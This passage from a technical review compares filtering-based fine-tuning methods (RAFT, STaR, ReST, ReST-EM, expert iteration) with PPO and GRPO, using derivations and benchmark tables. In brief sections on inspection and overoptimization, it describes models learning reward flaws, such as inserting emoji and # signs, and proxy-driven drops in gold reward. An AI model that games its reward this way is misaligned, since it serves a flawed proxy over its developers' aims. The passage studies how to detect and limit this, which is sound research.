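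Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a form of rejection sampling to apply a chi-squared penalty. This penalty averages the ratio of an output's new probability to its original one, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. If a new model returned the worthless output half the time, that output would be 500 times as likely as before, which would add about 3 to the KL divergence but 250 to the chi-squared penalty. The optimum under the chi-squared penalty raises an output's probability linearly with its reward above a cutoff, whereas the exponential tilt raises it exponentially. Huang and colleagues prove that the method achieves the best possible guarantee and that extra samples do not eventually make it worse.

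They tested the pessimistic method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with several base models and a reward model trained on general preferences. As n grew, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while its proxy score kept rising. With the pessimistic method, the proxy score levelled off at a point set by the penalty's strength, and accuracy held steady. The developer still has to choose that strength, which requires some knowledge of how far to trust the reward model, but drawing many samples is no longer a risk in itself.

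## RAFT: one filtering method tested on text and on images

RAFT moves the selection step of best-of-n into training. In 2023, Dong and colleagues compared it with policy-gradient methods on a language model and an image generator.

### One round of RAFT

In each round, RAFT keeps the best of K outputs for every prompt in a batch and fine-tunes the current model on them. In the main text runs, each batch had 2,048 prompts. With K = 32, RAFT generates and scores 65,536 responses per round but trains on only 2,048 of them, for two passes. An early version of the paper estimates computation by counting one unit for generating a response and two units each time the model trains on one. By that count, generation accounts for 89% of the computation in a round. Dong and colleagues concede that RAFT discards most of its samples, but argue that this saves computation in the backward pass, which is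 more demanding per response.

RAFT ranks responses to each prompt separately because the reward model was trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Reward scores aren't comparable across prompts, so ranking the whole batch together could favor some prompts over others.

RAFT samples and trains in separate steps, so the samples can also come from another model. Dong and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-2.7B on filtered responses from LLaMA-7B. GPT-Neo's reward rose from −1.23 to 0.74, compared with 0.21 when it was trained on its own filtered responses. PPO can't easily do the same, because its updates assume that the samples come from a recent version of the model being trained.

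### The language-model test

The text experiment used LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023, and HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which people marked the better of two replies. Dong and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA on the preferred replies. RAFT and PPO both started from this fine-tuned model and optimized scores from the same 3-billion-parameter reward model.

Besides reward, the RAFT paper reports perplexity on about 6,000 held-out replies that people had preferred. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a lower value means the model assigns those replies higher probability. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences in the model's output divided by the total number of two-word sequences, and unique-2 is the number of those sequences that appear exactly once.

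| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Unique-2 | Mean length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.77 | 3.78 | 0.250 | 110,759 | 145 |
| PPO, KL weight 0.1 | 2.08 | 4.16 | 0.262 | 102,437 | 128 |
| PPO, KL weight 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.47 | 0.265 | 101,260 | 125 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 2.14 | 3.92 | 0.263 | 117,588 | 146 |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 2.29 | 4.03 | 0.258 | 123,576 | 156 |

In the main comparison, RAFT with K = 32 scored higher on reward than PPO with a KL weight of 0.1 and lost less of the base model's ability to predict good replies. Both methods scored higher than the dataset's preferred replies, which averaged 1.87 on the same reward model.

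RAFT and PPO are closer in diversity than they look from their unique-2 counts. RAFT's count was 21% higher, but its responses were also 22% longer, and longer text tends to contain more one-off sequences. PPO scored slightly higher on distinct-2, though that measure tends to fall as text gets longer. RAFT's diversity also depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the draws are. At K = 8, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 during training raised the reward from 2.14 to 2.20 but cut distinct-2 from 0.263 to 0.230, below the base model's value.

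The reward model can't show whether the responses got better, so Dong and colleagues had seven people compare pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote them, and had GPT-4 judge pairs as well. Both preferred RAFT's responses to PPO's more often than the reverse. GPT-4 was told to ignore length, but RAFT's responses were longer and may still have benefited from that.

RAFT trained in 5 to 7 hours and PPO in 8.7, a modest time saving and much smaller than the one later reported for images.

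### Was PPO a fair opponent?

RAFT updated all of the model's weights, while PPO used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Dong and colleagues used LoRA because full PPO training did not fit in the memory of their eight GPUs. In an earlier test on film reviews, RAFT did about as well with LoRA as with full training, so the restriction may not have mattered much. But they tested this only for RAFT, and PPO may respond differently.

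PPO's memory limit meant that RAFT was also tested with a less accurate reward model. A 13-billion-parameter reward model predicted human preferences better than the 3-billion one (82% accuracy against 76%), but PPO ran out of memory with it. RAFT could have used the larger model, since it doesn't have to load all the models at once.

Dong and colleagues tuned PPO lightly, trying three KL weights, two learning rates, and either one or four passes over each batch. The comparison with RAFT depends on which of these settings is used. With a KL weight of 0.05, PPO earned a slightly higher reward than RAFT at K = 8, but its perplexity was much worse. RAFT had the better balance of reward and perplexity only above a reward of about 1.85, and Dong and colleagues say that PPO may be preferable for changing a model only slightly.

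The film-review test is a reason for more caution. RAFT's trade-off in that test was worse than PPO's at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and better at a smaller one. Dong and colleagues tried more than ten times to get PPO to converge at the smaller rate, without success. The results table in that early version lists a reward of 1.03 for PPO and 0.43 for RAFT at equal perplexity, although the introduction calls RAFT's trade-off superior.

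Another experiment added random noise to the reward. PPO learned more slowly and reached a lower true reward, while RAFT's results hardly changed. This is partly expected because RAFT ranks responses, and a bias that raises every score for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. GRPO's group average would cancel that bias too. The experiment probably exaggerates PPO's weakness, since it was run without first centring the rewards near zero, which according to the paper typically makes PPO more stable and has no effect on RAFT.

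The text results are good evidence that RAFT was an easy method to get working in 2023. They are much weaker evidence that filtering beats policy gradients in general, because the PPO runs differed from the RAFT runs in many other ways.

### Restoring small pictures

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, normally produces images of 512 by 512 pixels and often fails at 256 by 256. Smaller images are useful because they take only about 20% as long to generate, according to *an alternative of ppo towards alignment*, a LessWrong forum post that introduced RAFT.

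For the reward, Dong and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor, a network that rates how attractive a picture is. The training prompts were ten object names, such as "airplane", "cat" and "truck", and the filter kept one picture in 20. A version of the paper from before the comparison with DDPO gives these means and standard deviations:

| Measure | Training prompts, before | Training prompts, after | Unseen prompts, before | Unseen prompts, after |
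| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aesthetic score | 4.63 ± 0.44 | 6.14 ± 0.49 | 4.64 ± 0.71 | 6.07 ± 0.60 |
| CLIP score | 23.4 ± 4.8 | 27.3 ± 1.4 | 21.6 ± 4.6 | 26.7 ± 4.5 |

The aesthetic score rose by 1.51 on the training prompts and by 1.43 on unseen object names, so most of what the model learned applied to pictures of this size in general rather than only to the ten training objects. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, also rose, although the reward didn't include it. When training stopped, the pictures scored higher on aesthetics and still matched their subjects.

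On the training prompts, the spread of CLIP scores shrank from 4.8 to 1.4. Either fewer failed pictures or many near-copies of the same picture could cause this. The spread of the aesthetic scores stayed steady, which is slight evidence against near-copies, but ruling them out would require a direct measure of diversity.

According to the LessWrong post, PPO could not be applied directly to Stable Diffusion. Black and colleagues soon provided a way around this with DDPO, a policy-gradient method that treats each denoising step as a decision. In the final version of their paper, Dong and colleagues report that DDPO reached scores similar to RAFT's but took about 49 times as long (415 minutes compared with 8.4). They attribute the difference to DDPO's step-by-step approach, whereas RAFT treats the whole image as one decision.

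A ratio like that depends heavily on when each run stops. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) tracked DDPO on an aesthetic reward over 500 epochs. It also measured diversity with LPIPS-A, which is based on the perceptual distance between images, and quality with ImageReward, a reward model trained on human preferences. DDPO was not optimizing ImageReward.

| DDPO epochs | Aesthetic score | Diversity (LPIPS-A) | ImageReward | GPU hours |
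| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 100 | 6.08 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 18.1 |
| 200 | 6.44 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 36.1 |
| 300 | 6.70 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 54.2 |
| 400 | 6.84 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 72.2 |
| 500 | 6.82 | 0.44 | −0.44 | 90.3 |

The first 100 epochs of DDPO raised the aesthetic score by 0.68 and slightly raised ImageReward. The next 300 added 0.76 to the aesthetic score but greatly lowered ImageReward. The last 100 didn't improve the aesthetic score. Someone who ran DDPO for 500 epochs would report using five times as much compute as someone who stopped at 100, and a worse model by most measures.

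This doesn't account for a 49-fold speed advantage. But ten one-word prompts are an easy case for supervised training on a few selected pictures, and the base model could already draw the objects at a larger size. The speed advantage may be much smaller on a broad set of prompts, or on a task where the base model rarely produces good samples.

### How repeated filtering compounds

RAFT's rounds build on one another, so a small K says little about the total amount of optimization. Rank all possible outputs from worst (0) to best (1), as in the derivation of best-of-n's KL. A single draw falls at or below rank u with probability u. All n draws do so with probability uⁿ, so this is also the probability for the best of them. If the model fits the kept outputs perfectly, a single draw from the new model now has that distribution. The next round raises it to the power n again:

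(uⁿ)ⁿ = u^(n²)

After k rounds the exponent is n^k, so k rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-(n^k). This is why two rounds of best-of-2 matched best-of-4 in the three-output example. *BOND* (2024), which trains a model to imitate best-of-n, uses this rule.

Ten rounds of best-of-8 draw only 80 outputs per prompt but are equivalent to best-of-1,073,741,824. A developer who would never run best-of-1,000,000 directly would pass that level in the seventh round. After ten rounds, the usual formula gives a KL of 19.8 nats, about twice the largest value in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiment.

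Exponential weighting also compounds, but its exponents add. Each round of reward-weighted regression multiplies an output's probability by exp(βr), so k rounds multiply it by exp(kβr), and two rounds with β = 1 equal one round with β = 2. If rewards are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the KL after k rounds with β = 1 is k²/2 nats, which is 0.5 nats after one round and 50 after ten. Repeated best-of-8 has a higher KL after one round, at 1.2 nats, but each later round adds only about log 8, or 2.1 nats.

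These calculations assume a perfect fit, and RAFT fell far short of one in the text experiment. At a temperature of 1.0, the best of 32 responses from the base model had an average reward of 3.43, which a single perfect round would have matched. The model scored 2.29 after all its rounds of RAFT training. Assuming Gaussian rewards, its gain over the base model is roughly what best-of-5 would give. The shortfall is not surprising, since the network has to learn from 2,048 examples per round and generalize to prompts it hasn't seen.

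The compounding rule is therefore best read as describing where the procedure is heading. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) adds that one round of this kind of training can make a model at most as good as best-of-n sampling from the model it started from. Further improvement requires more rounds, and the number of rounds then limits optimization in place of n. *BOND* keeps n small and trains towards the best-of-n distribution of an "anchor" model, which it updates during training. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes one way to update the anchor, using an exponential moving average. Updating the anchor gradually makes training more stable, but the developer still has to decide when to stop.

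RAFT aims only to improve a single draw from the model. Developers who plan to keep using best-of-n after training may want a different objective. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes work by Chow and colleagues that trains the model to do well when best-of-n selects from its outputs. The model learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, because varied candidates give best-of-n more to choose from.

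### Can inspection catch reward hacking?

Dong and colleagues argue that filtering mitigates reward hacking because developers can inspect the kept outputs before training on them. In an earlier run, the reward model mistakenly gave higher scores to responses with emoji and the # sign, and the language model soon began to put them in random places. The researchers noticed the problem when the diversity of the filtered data fell sharply, and they fixed it by cleaning or deleting the affected responses.

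Developers can inspect the samples from both PPO and RAFT. RAFT's practical advantage is that its selected outputs form an ordinary dataset, so a developer can delete a bad example without changing the reward model or the training code.

How much time this gives depends on how fast a flaw compounds from round to round. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a flaw, and the reward model always ranks responses with that flaw highest. With K = 8 and a model that fits the kept responses perfectly, about 2 of the 2,048 kept responses have the flaw in the first round, 13 in the second, 102 in the third, 688 in the fourth and 1,971 in the fifth. Someone who reads 100 kept responses per round has about an even chance of seeing no example in the first two rounds. They would see about five in the third round, and by the fourth the flaw affects a third of the data. The flaw spreads more slowly in real training,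 but a single check at the start would still miss it.

Inspection also only works if people can recognize the flaw. They can easily spot misplaced emoji, but not a slight preference for confident or wordy answers, especially when each kept response looks reasonable on its own.

Dong and colleagues' test shows that filtering does not generally prevent overoptimization. They treated the 3-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and optimized against two weaker proxies, based on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). Under both RAFT and PPO, the gold reward first rose and then fell. With the GPT-2 proxy, RAFT reached a much higher gold reward than PPO but then dropped significantly as training continued. With the larger proxy, RAFT's peak was only slightly higher than PPO's, and the decline was much smaller.

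The gold reward usually began to fall when the proxy reward levelled off or grew more slowly, so Dong and colleagues recommend stopping early. A developer can watch for that slowdown without a gold model, although results from two proxies are weak evidence that it will always appear in time to stop training.

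## Expert iteration and ReST against PPO

RAFT is one of several methods that repeatedly sample outputs, select some of them, and train on the selection. RAFT selects by ranking, but some others use a threshold or a verifier, and some return to the base model before each round of training. In 2023 and 2024, researchers compared two of these methods with PPO on translation and school mathematics.

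### From board games to written reasoning

Expert iteration began as a way to play board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied it to Hex. A neural network suggests moves, and a tree search uses the suggestions to look ahead and find better ones. The network then learns to imitate the search, which makes the next search stronger. Most language-model versions drop the tree search, so the "expert" is the model plus a filter.

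*STaR* (2022), by Zelikman and colleagues, applied the loop to written reasoning. The model works through each question step by step, and the developer keeps the solutions that end in the right answer. For questions the model gets wrong, the developer reveals the answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. The model then trains on both sets, and the loop repeats. A survey, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), reports gains on tests such as CommonsenseQA comparable to those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger.

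STaR needs a starting model that can get some answers right other than by luck. GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, bad reasoning reaches the right answer about half the time and so passes the filter. *EpiCaR* (2026) adds that when STaR improves accuracy, it often makes the model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right. STaR also discards failed attempts, whereas a later version, V-STaR, uses them to train a verifier. The survey reports that this improves results on code and maths by 4% to 17%.

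### ReST and the rising threshold

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) used a reward model instead of an answer key and tested the loop on machine translation. In the Grow step, the model translates every source sentence many times, and the developer adds these translations to the original human ones. In the Improve step, the developer fine-tunes the model on the translations whose reward exceeds a threshold. Several Improve steps follow each Grow step, and the threshold rises each time, for example from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each Improve step starts from the model the previous one produced and uses a lower learning rate.

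Raising the threshold once the model has fitted the kept translations lets it learn more from the same batch, although each increase leaves fewer examples. This reuse matters because sampling takes a lot of compute.

On a German–English benchmark, Gulcehre and colleagues compared ReST with PPO:

| Method | Average reward | Distinct samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised model | 70.9 | 16 million |
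| ReST, one Grow step, no Improve steps | 71.9 | 16 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 million |
| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 | 32 million |
| PPO | 71.6 | 24 million |

PPO's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, also fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues read the drop as possible reward hacking, but reward hacking should produce a high reward, and PPO gained only 0.7 points of reward over the supervised model. This looks more like a failed run, which makes it poor evidence about PPO in general. ReST also kept human translations in its training data, which probably helped prevent a similar drop.

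ReST also overoptimized its reward model. Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the supervised model, but their ranking of the versions did not match the reward model's. Raters preferred a single Grow step, although a second one raised the reward further. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest retraining the reward model on human judgments of fresh samples between Grow steps.

### ReST-EM and the return to the base model

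*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) simplified ReST for problems with checkable answers. Its version, ReST-EM, trains only on solutions that the model generated and a verifier accepted. It omits ReST's rising reward threshold, which would have no effect when rewards are only 0 or 1. It also omits STaR's hints, which in early tests produced many solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning.

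The other change was to restart training from the base model in every round. The latest model generates new solutions, and the developer fine-tunes the base model on them. On the APPS programming problems, this did about as well as continuing from the previous round's model. It did much better on HumanEval, a programming test outside the training data.

Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 on APPS. They kept at most 10 correct solutions for each problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. On MATH, accuracy rose by 5.9 points for a small PaLM 2 model and 6.3 points for a large one. The gains on APPS were 5.6 and 6.4 points. The large model's pass@k also improved at every k they tested, usually most at k = 1.

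Most of the improvement came in the first round. After that, accuracy on the training problems kept rising steadily, but test accuracy gained little on MATH and fell in the second round on APPS. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 for MATH. Later rounds still helped on MATH, where the large model reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many samples per problem.

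Singh and colleagues also trained on one solution for each of about 5,000 MATH questions, and model-written solutions gave higher test accuracy than human-written ones. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself. They did not run PPO, so none of these results show whether filtering beats it.

### Three methods on the same maths problems

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Havrilla, Du and colleagues used PPO to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on two sets of school word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer.

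For expert iteration, Havrilla and colleagues drew 96 solutions per question, removed wrong and duplicate ones, and fine-tuned on the rest. Like Singh and colleagues, they restarted from the pretrained model each round, and they found this crucial for the best results. For PPO, they drew four solutions per question, reused each batch for four passes, and included a KL penalty. The third method, return-conditioned training, labels each step of a solution as good or bad, depending on whether continuations from that point usually reach the right answer. The model trains on both kinds of steps, and the user then asks it for good ones.

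The table gives accuracy with a single answer, followed by pass@96, both in percent.

| Task and starting model | Method | 7B | 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, after training on human solutions | None | 41 / 72 | 48 / 84 |
| | Expert iteration | 48 / 80 | 53 / 88 |
| | PPO | 44 / 77 | 51 / 85 |
| | PPO with a learned reward model | 46 / 79 | 51 / 83 |
| | Return-conditioned training | 45 / 73 | 51 / 83 |
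| GSM8K, pretrained model | None | 5 / 22 | 3 / 27 |
| | Expert iteration | 31 / 45 | 40 / 83 |
| | PPO | 32 / 50 | 41 / 83 |
| SVAMP, pretrained model | None | 6 / 30 | 5 / 36 |
| | Expert iteration | 58 / 70 | 69 / 93 |
| | PPO | 44 / 72 | 51 / 89 |

Expert iteration clearly won on SVAMP, but the methods were close on GSM8K. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a two-point lead over the best PPO run is weak evidence of a real difference. PPO used LoRA here, as it did in the RAFT comparison.

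Starting from the model trained on human solutions, PPO peaked after about 60,000 sampled solutions, and expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Both still took about a day, because PPO's memory needs slowed its sampling. Much of expert iteration's sampling was unnecessary. In the runs from the pretrained model, Havrilla and colleagues cut the number of solutions per question from 96 to 4. Expert iteration then needed about as many samples as PPO on GSM8K, and its final accuracy was only a few points lower. The similar sample counts are surprising because PPO is usually far more sample-efficient when a network learns from scratch.

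Their explanation is that no method explored much. A pretrained model already assigns some probability to many correct solutions, and each algorithm mostly made those more likely. The best evidence is that expert iteration's pass@96 of 80% was only a modest gain over the 76% that the 7B model reached after two passes over the human solutions. Two more passes lowered that 76% to 72%. Rewards for intermediate steps also did not raise final accuracy, as one would expect if the difficulty was finding new solutions rather than assigning credit for them.

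The 13B model's pass@96 on GSM8K rose from 27% to 83% without any human solutions, but training on human solutions gave 84%. These similar scores fit the view that both kinds of training brought out abilities the model already had, so the rise is not clear evidence of exploration. The experiment shows that these algorithms explored little with these models and budgets, not that reinforcement learning cannot find new solutions.

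Havrilla and colleagues also expected PPO to do better when the reward is an unreliable model of human preference, because PPO's clipping and KL penalty limit drift. They list the ReST paper among the studies that support this, although ReST beat PPO in that paper's own comparison.

Later developers continued to use on-policy reinforcement learning. OpenAI and DeepSeek trained their reasoning models o1 and R1 with it, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Some newer methods combine filtering with policy-gradient updates. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses rewards to select promising beginnings of solutions, has the model complete them again, and applies a policy-gradient update to the completions. On several coding benchmarks, it beat plain GRPO and a version of ReST that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

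### The same first step

The similar scores are less surprising given how closely the two updates are related. For one prompt, the expected reward is Σ p(y) · r(y). Since ∇p = p · ∇ log p, its gradient is

Σ p(y) · r(y) · ∇ log p(y)

Now suppose an earlier model, p_old, produced the samples. Reward-weighted training on them maximizes Σ p_old(y) · r(y) · log p(y), whose gradient is

Σ p_old(y) · r(y) · ∇ log p(y)

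The two gradients differ only in which distribution the samples come from. At the start of a round, p equals p_old, so the first gradient step is the same. Gulcehre and colleagues make the same observation about ReST, where the filter's 0 or 1 replaces the reward.

The two methods diverge after that. In the three-output example, with its softmax scores, the supervised gradient for output i is p_old(i) · r(i) − p(i) · 0.5, where 0.5 is the old model's mean reward. At first this equals the policy gradient. With more steps on the same samples, the model settles at probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4 for A, B and C, where the supervised gradient is zero. The policy gradient there is −0.24 for B and +0.24 for C, so policy-gradient training with fresh samples would keep moving probability towards C.

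A second difference is the baseline, which strongly affects the update from an individual sample. Without a baseline, if the base model draws B, the update raises B's score by 0.7 and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities, so C falls by 0.1 although it is the best output. If the model draws A, whose reward is 0, the scores don't change. With a baseline of 0.5, drawing A lowers A's score by 0.20 and raises the scores of the outputs that weren't sampled, B by 0.15 and C by 0.05.

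*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies this idea to supervised training. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every correct answer a weight of 1, however often the model already solves the problem. The method subtracts the model's current success probability as a baseline, so a correct answer has a weight of 0.1 if the model succeeds 90% of the time and 0.9 if it succeeds 10% of the time.

Discarding failures helps when samples are old. Log p has no lower limit, so a model that trains repeatedly on the same failure can keep lowering that failure's probability indefinitely and damage the rest of its behavior. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that removing failures puts an upper bound on the objective and makes training stable. However, the model then stays close to the one that produced the samples, and it stops improving until the developer draws new ones. PPO keeps the failures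 and relies on clipping and frequent resampling for stability.

### Filtered training as expectation-maximization

The "EM" in ReST-EM stands for expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method that improves a lower bound in alternating steps. Let f(r) be a rising, non-negative function of the reward. For any distribution q over outputs,

log E_p[f(r)] ≥ E_q[log f(r)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first step holds the model p fixed and chooses the best q, which is proportional to f(r) · p and makes the bound equal to the true value. The second step holds q fixed and updates the model to maximize E_q[log p], the only term that depends on the model. This is supervised training on reweighted samples. Because the bound starts the second step equal to the true value and neither step can lower it, the true value can't fall either.

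In the three-output example with f(r) = r, the log of the expected reward starts at log 0.5, or −0.69. The first step sets q to 0, 0.6 and 0.4 for the three outputs. After the model fits q perfectly, the bound is 0.28 and the log of the expected reward is log 1.4, or 0.34. The procedure is ReST-EM if f is a 0-or-1 filter and reward-weighted regression if f is exponential.

The guarantee assumes an exact fit and unlimited samples and covers only the training prompts, so it doesn't rule out the second-round decline on APPS. It also concerns the logarithm of expected reward, which gives every prompt equal weight, however rarely the model solves it. Keeping all correct solutions instead gives more weight to easy prompts. Singh and colleagues' cap reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it. With 32 samples, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time contributes about three solutions, and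 an easy one contributes ten.

Qin and Springenberg (2025) derived a related bound on expected reward itself, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the proof. Let u = p(y)/p_old(y), the ratio of new to old probability. The expected reward is then the average of u · r over the old samples. Since u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u,

E_p[r] ≥ E_old[r · (1 + log u)]

The right-hand side is the objective of filtered fine-tuning, apart from a constant. The bound is exact at u = 1 and loosens quickly as u moves away from 1. It is 1.69 when u is 2 and only 3.30 when u is 10. Filtered fine-tuning therefore rewards the model too little for making a good output much more likely.

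To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg multiply each sample's weight by u. If the developer recalculates the weights at each step and treats them as constants, the gradient is again the exact policy gradient, even on old samples. But the weights can become very large, so the method clips them. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) used limits of 0.2 and 1.8 when it tested the method for comparison. PPO clips the same ratio, so the tightened version of filtered training is close to PPO without the baseline.

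### When selecting beats training

A developer could also leave the generator unchanged and train only a verifier to choose among its outputs. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach, best-of-n, with supervised fine-tuning in a simplified setting where the model writes strings of T bits. Fine-tuning trains the model on n correct examples to predict the next bit. Best-of-n trains a verifier on n of the base model's outputs, each labeled right or wrong, and then uses it to choose among new outputs.

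Fine-tuning does better than best-of-N when the examples follow one consistent rule that the model can learn. Its error then shrinks like log(T)/n, where T is the response length and n is the number of examples. If only the last bit of the response counts, the error of best-of-N can grow in proportion to T, because the verifier has to learn how a long chain of steps leads to that bit.

If the model can't represent the rule exactly, fine-tuning can fail completely. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case in which fine-tuning earns zero reward, although one of the two available models would earn full reward. Fine-tuning fails there because the model is trained to predict each bit from the correct earlier bits, but in use it has to continue from its own, so an early error can make the later bits wrong. Best-of-n avoids this problem because its verifier is trained on complete outputs from the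 base model.

Best-of-n can also outperform fine-tuning when the examples reach the right answer in different ways. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict every bit, including those that don't affect the result, and in the worst case it needs a number of examples proportional to T. For a finite set of candidate models, the guarantee for best-of-n depends on how often the base model succeeds but not on T. With 10,000 training examples, the theory requires about 87 candidates per prompt if the base model is right 10% of the time, and over 900 if it is right 1% of the time.

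The theory covers one round of training on correct answers from another source, so it applies only loosely to ReST or expert iteration. Solutions that pass a final-answer check reach the answer in different ways, which favors the verifier. But the model generated these solutions itself, so it can probably represent them well.

A reward model contains no information beyond the human preferences it learned from, and sampling from the language model adds none, so training directly on the preferences should do at least as well as training a reward model first. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods lead to the same result if optimization is exact and the reward model and the generator can represent equivalent sets of functions.

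Swamy and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train Pythia models to summarize text. DPO raises the probability of the better text in a pair relative to the worse one. The offline version used the original human comparisons. The online version drew 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same comparisons, and paired the best with the worst. The online version did better with the same optimizer, settings and number of steps. Nearly tripling the number of online prompts hardly helped, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples simply make optimization easier.

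Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Limited data is therefore enough to train a reward model, and training against that model rules out many generators that would also have fitted the preferences. In support of this, a much smaller reward model selected summaries almost as well as one the size of the generator.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should also vanish when judging is as hard as writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. With two-word summaries, online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. They also tried a reward that counts overlap with a human reference summary, which a judge could score only by knowing the reference, and a judge who knew it could write it out. Online training gave no improvement with this reward.

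Both tests changed the task as well as the difficulty of judging it, so other explanations remain possible. The experiments also used DPO in every condition, so the online advantage came from the reward model and the fresh samples, without PPO. Expert iteration and ReST also use fresh samples, so if the explanation is right, they should get much of the same benefit when they select with a learned reward model. With an exact verifier, there is no judge to learn, so this argument gives no reason to prefer either family.

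## Filtered fine-tuning against GRPO when answers can be checked

With an exact verifier, filtered fine-tuning and GRPO both start from a batch of sampled answers marked right or wrong. Filtered fine-tuning trains only on the right answers, while GRPO also trains against the wrong ones. Developers also usually draw new samples much more often for GRPO. Since 2025, several studies have examined how much these differences matter, and their main results appear to conflict.

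### What eight answers contribute

For each prompt, GRPO draws a group of G answers and gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose two of eight answers are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Filtered fine-tuning gives the two right answers a weight of 1 and drops the other six.

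If all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, neither method learns from it, because GRPO gets no gradient and the filter has nothing to keep. If all eight are right, GRPO again gets no gradient, but a filter that keeps every right answer trains on all eight.

This affects how much each prompt counts. If a share p of the G answers to a prompt is right, GRPO's total weight on the right answers is G·√(p(1 − p)), which is the same for p and 1 − p. With eight answers, a single right one gets an advantage of 2.65, while seven right ones get 0.38 each, which also adds up to 2.65. The filter gives the prompt with seven right answers seven times as much weight as the prompt with one.

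For every token in an answer, GRPO multiplies the answer's advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled. With the usual clipping limit of 0.2, a token in a right answer stops contributing to the gradient once its probability exceeds 1.2 times the original, and a token in a wrong answer stops once its probability falls below 0.8 times the original.

The standard version also includes a KL penalty in the loss. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference model with the latest trained one. The penalty then limits drift from a recent checkpoint, so the model can still move far from the base model.

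### A filter that nearly matches GRPO

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on about 860,000 maths problems. Each iteration sampled four answers from the current model for each of 1,024 prompts. Their version of RAFT trains on every correct answer, not just one per prompt. RAFT++ adds GRPO's probability ratios and clipping but still trains only on correct answers. They also ran a plain policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline.

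The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks, in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Plain policy gradient | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| Plain policy gradient without all-right and all-wrong groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

On the Qwen model, RAFT finished 4 points behind GRPO. RAFT++, which corrects for how the model changes over several steps on the same samples, closed almost all of that gap while still training only on correct answers. Most of RAFT's disadvantage there therefore came from lacking this correction. The correction needs clipping to work, since RAFT with importance ratios but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

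PPO's low score is harder to interpret. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that PPO can do about as well as GRPO when well tuned, but that the tuning takes extra computation.

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. The entropy of RAFT++ also fell much faster. Xiong and colleagues think this explains the slowdown, because a model with low entropy seldom tries a different line of reasoning. To test this with the Llama model, they raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, letting unlikely tokens gain more probability. Entropy was then more stable, and RAFT++ did better late in training.

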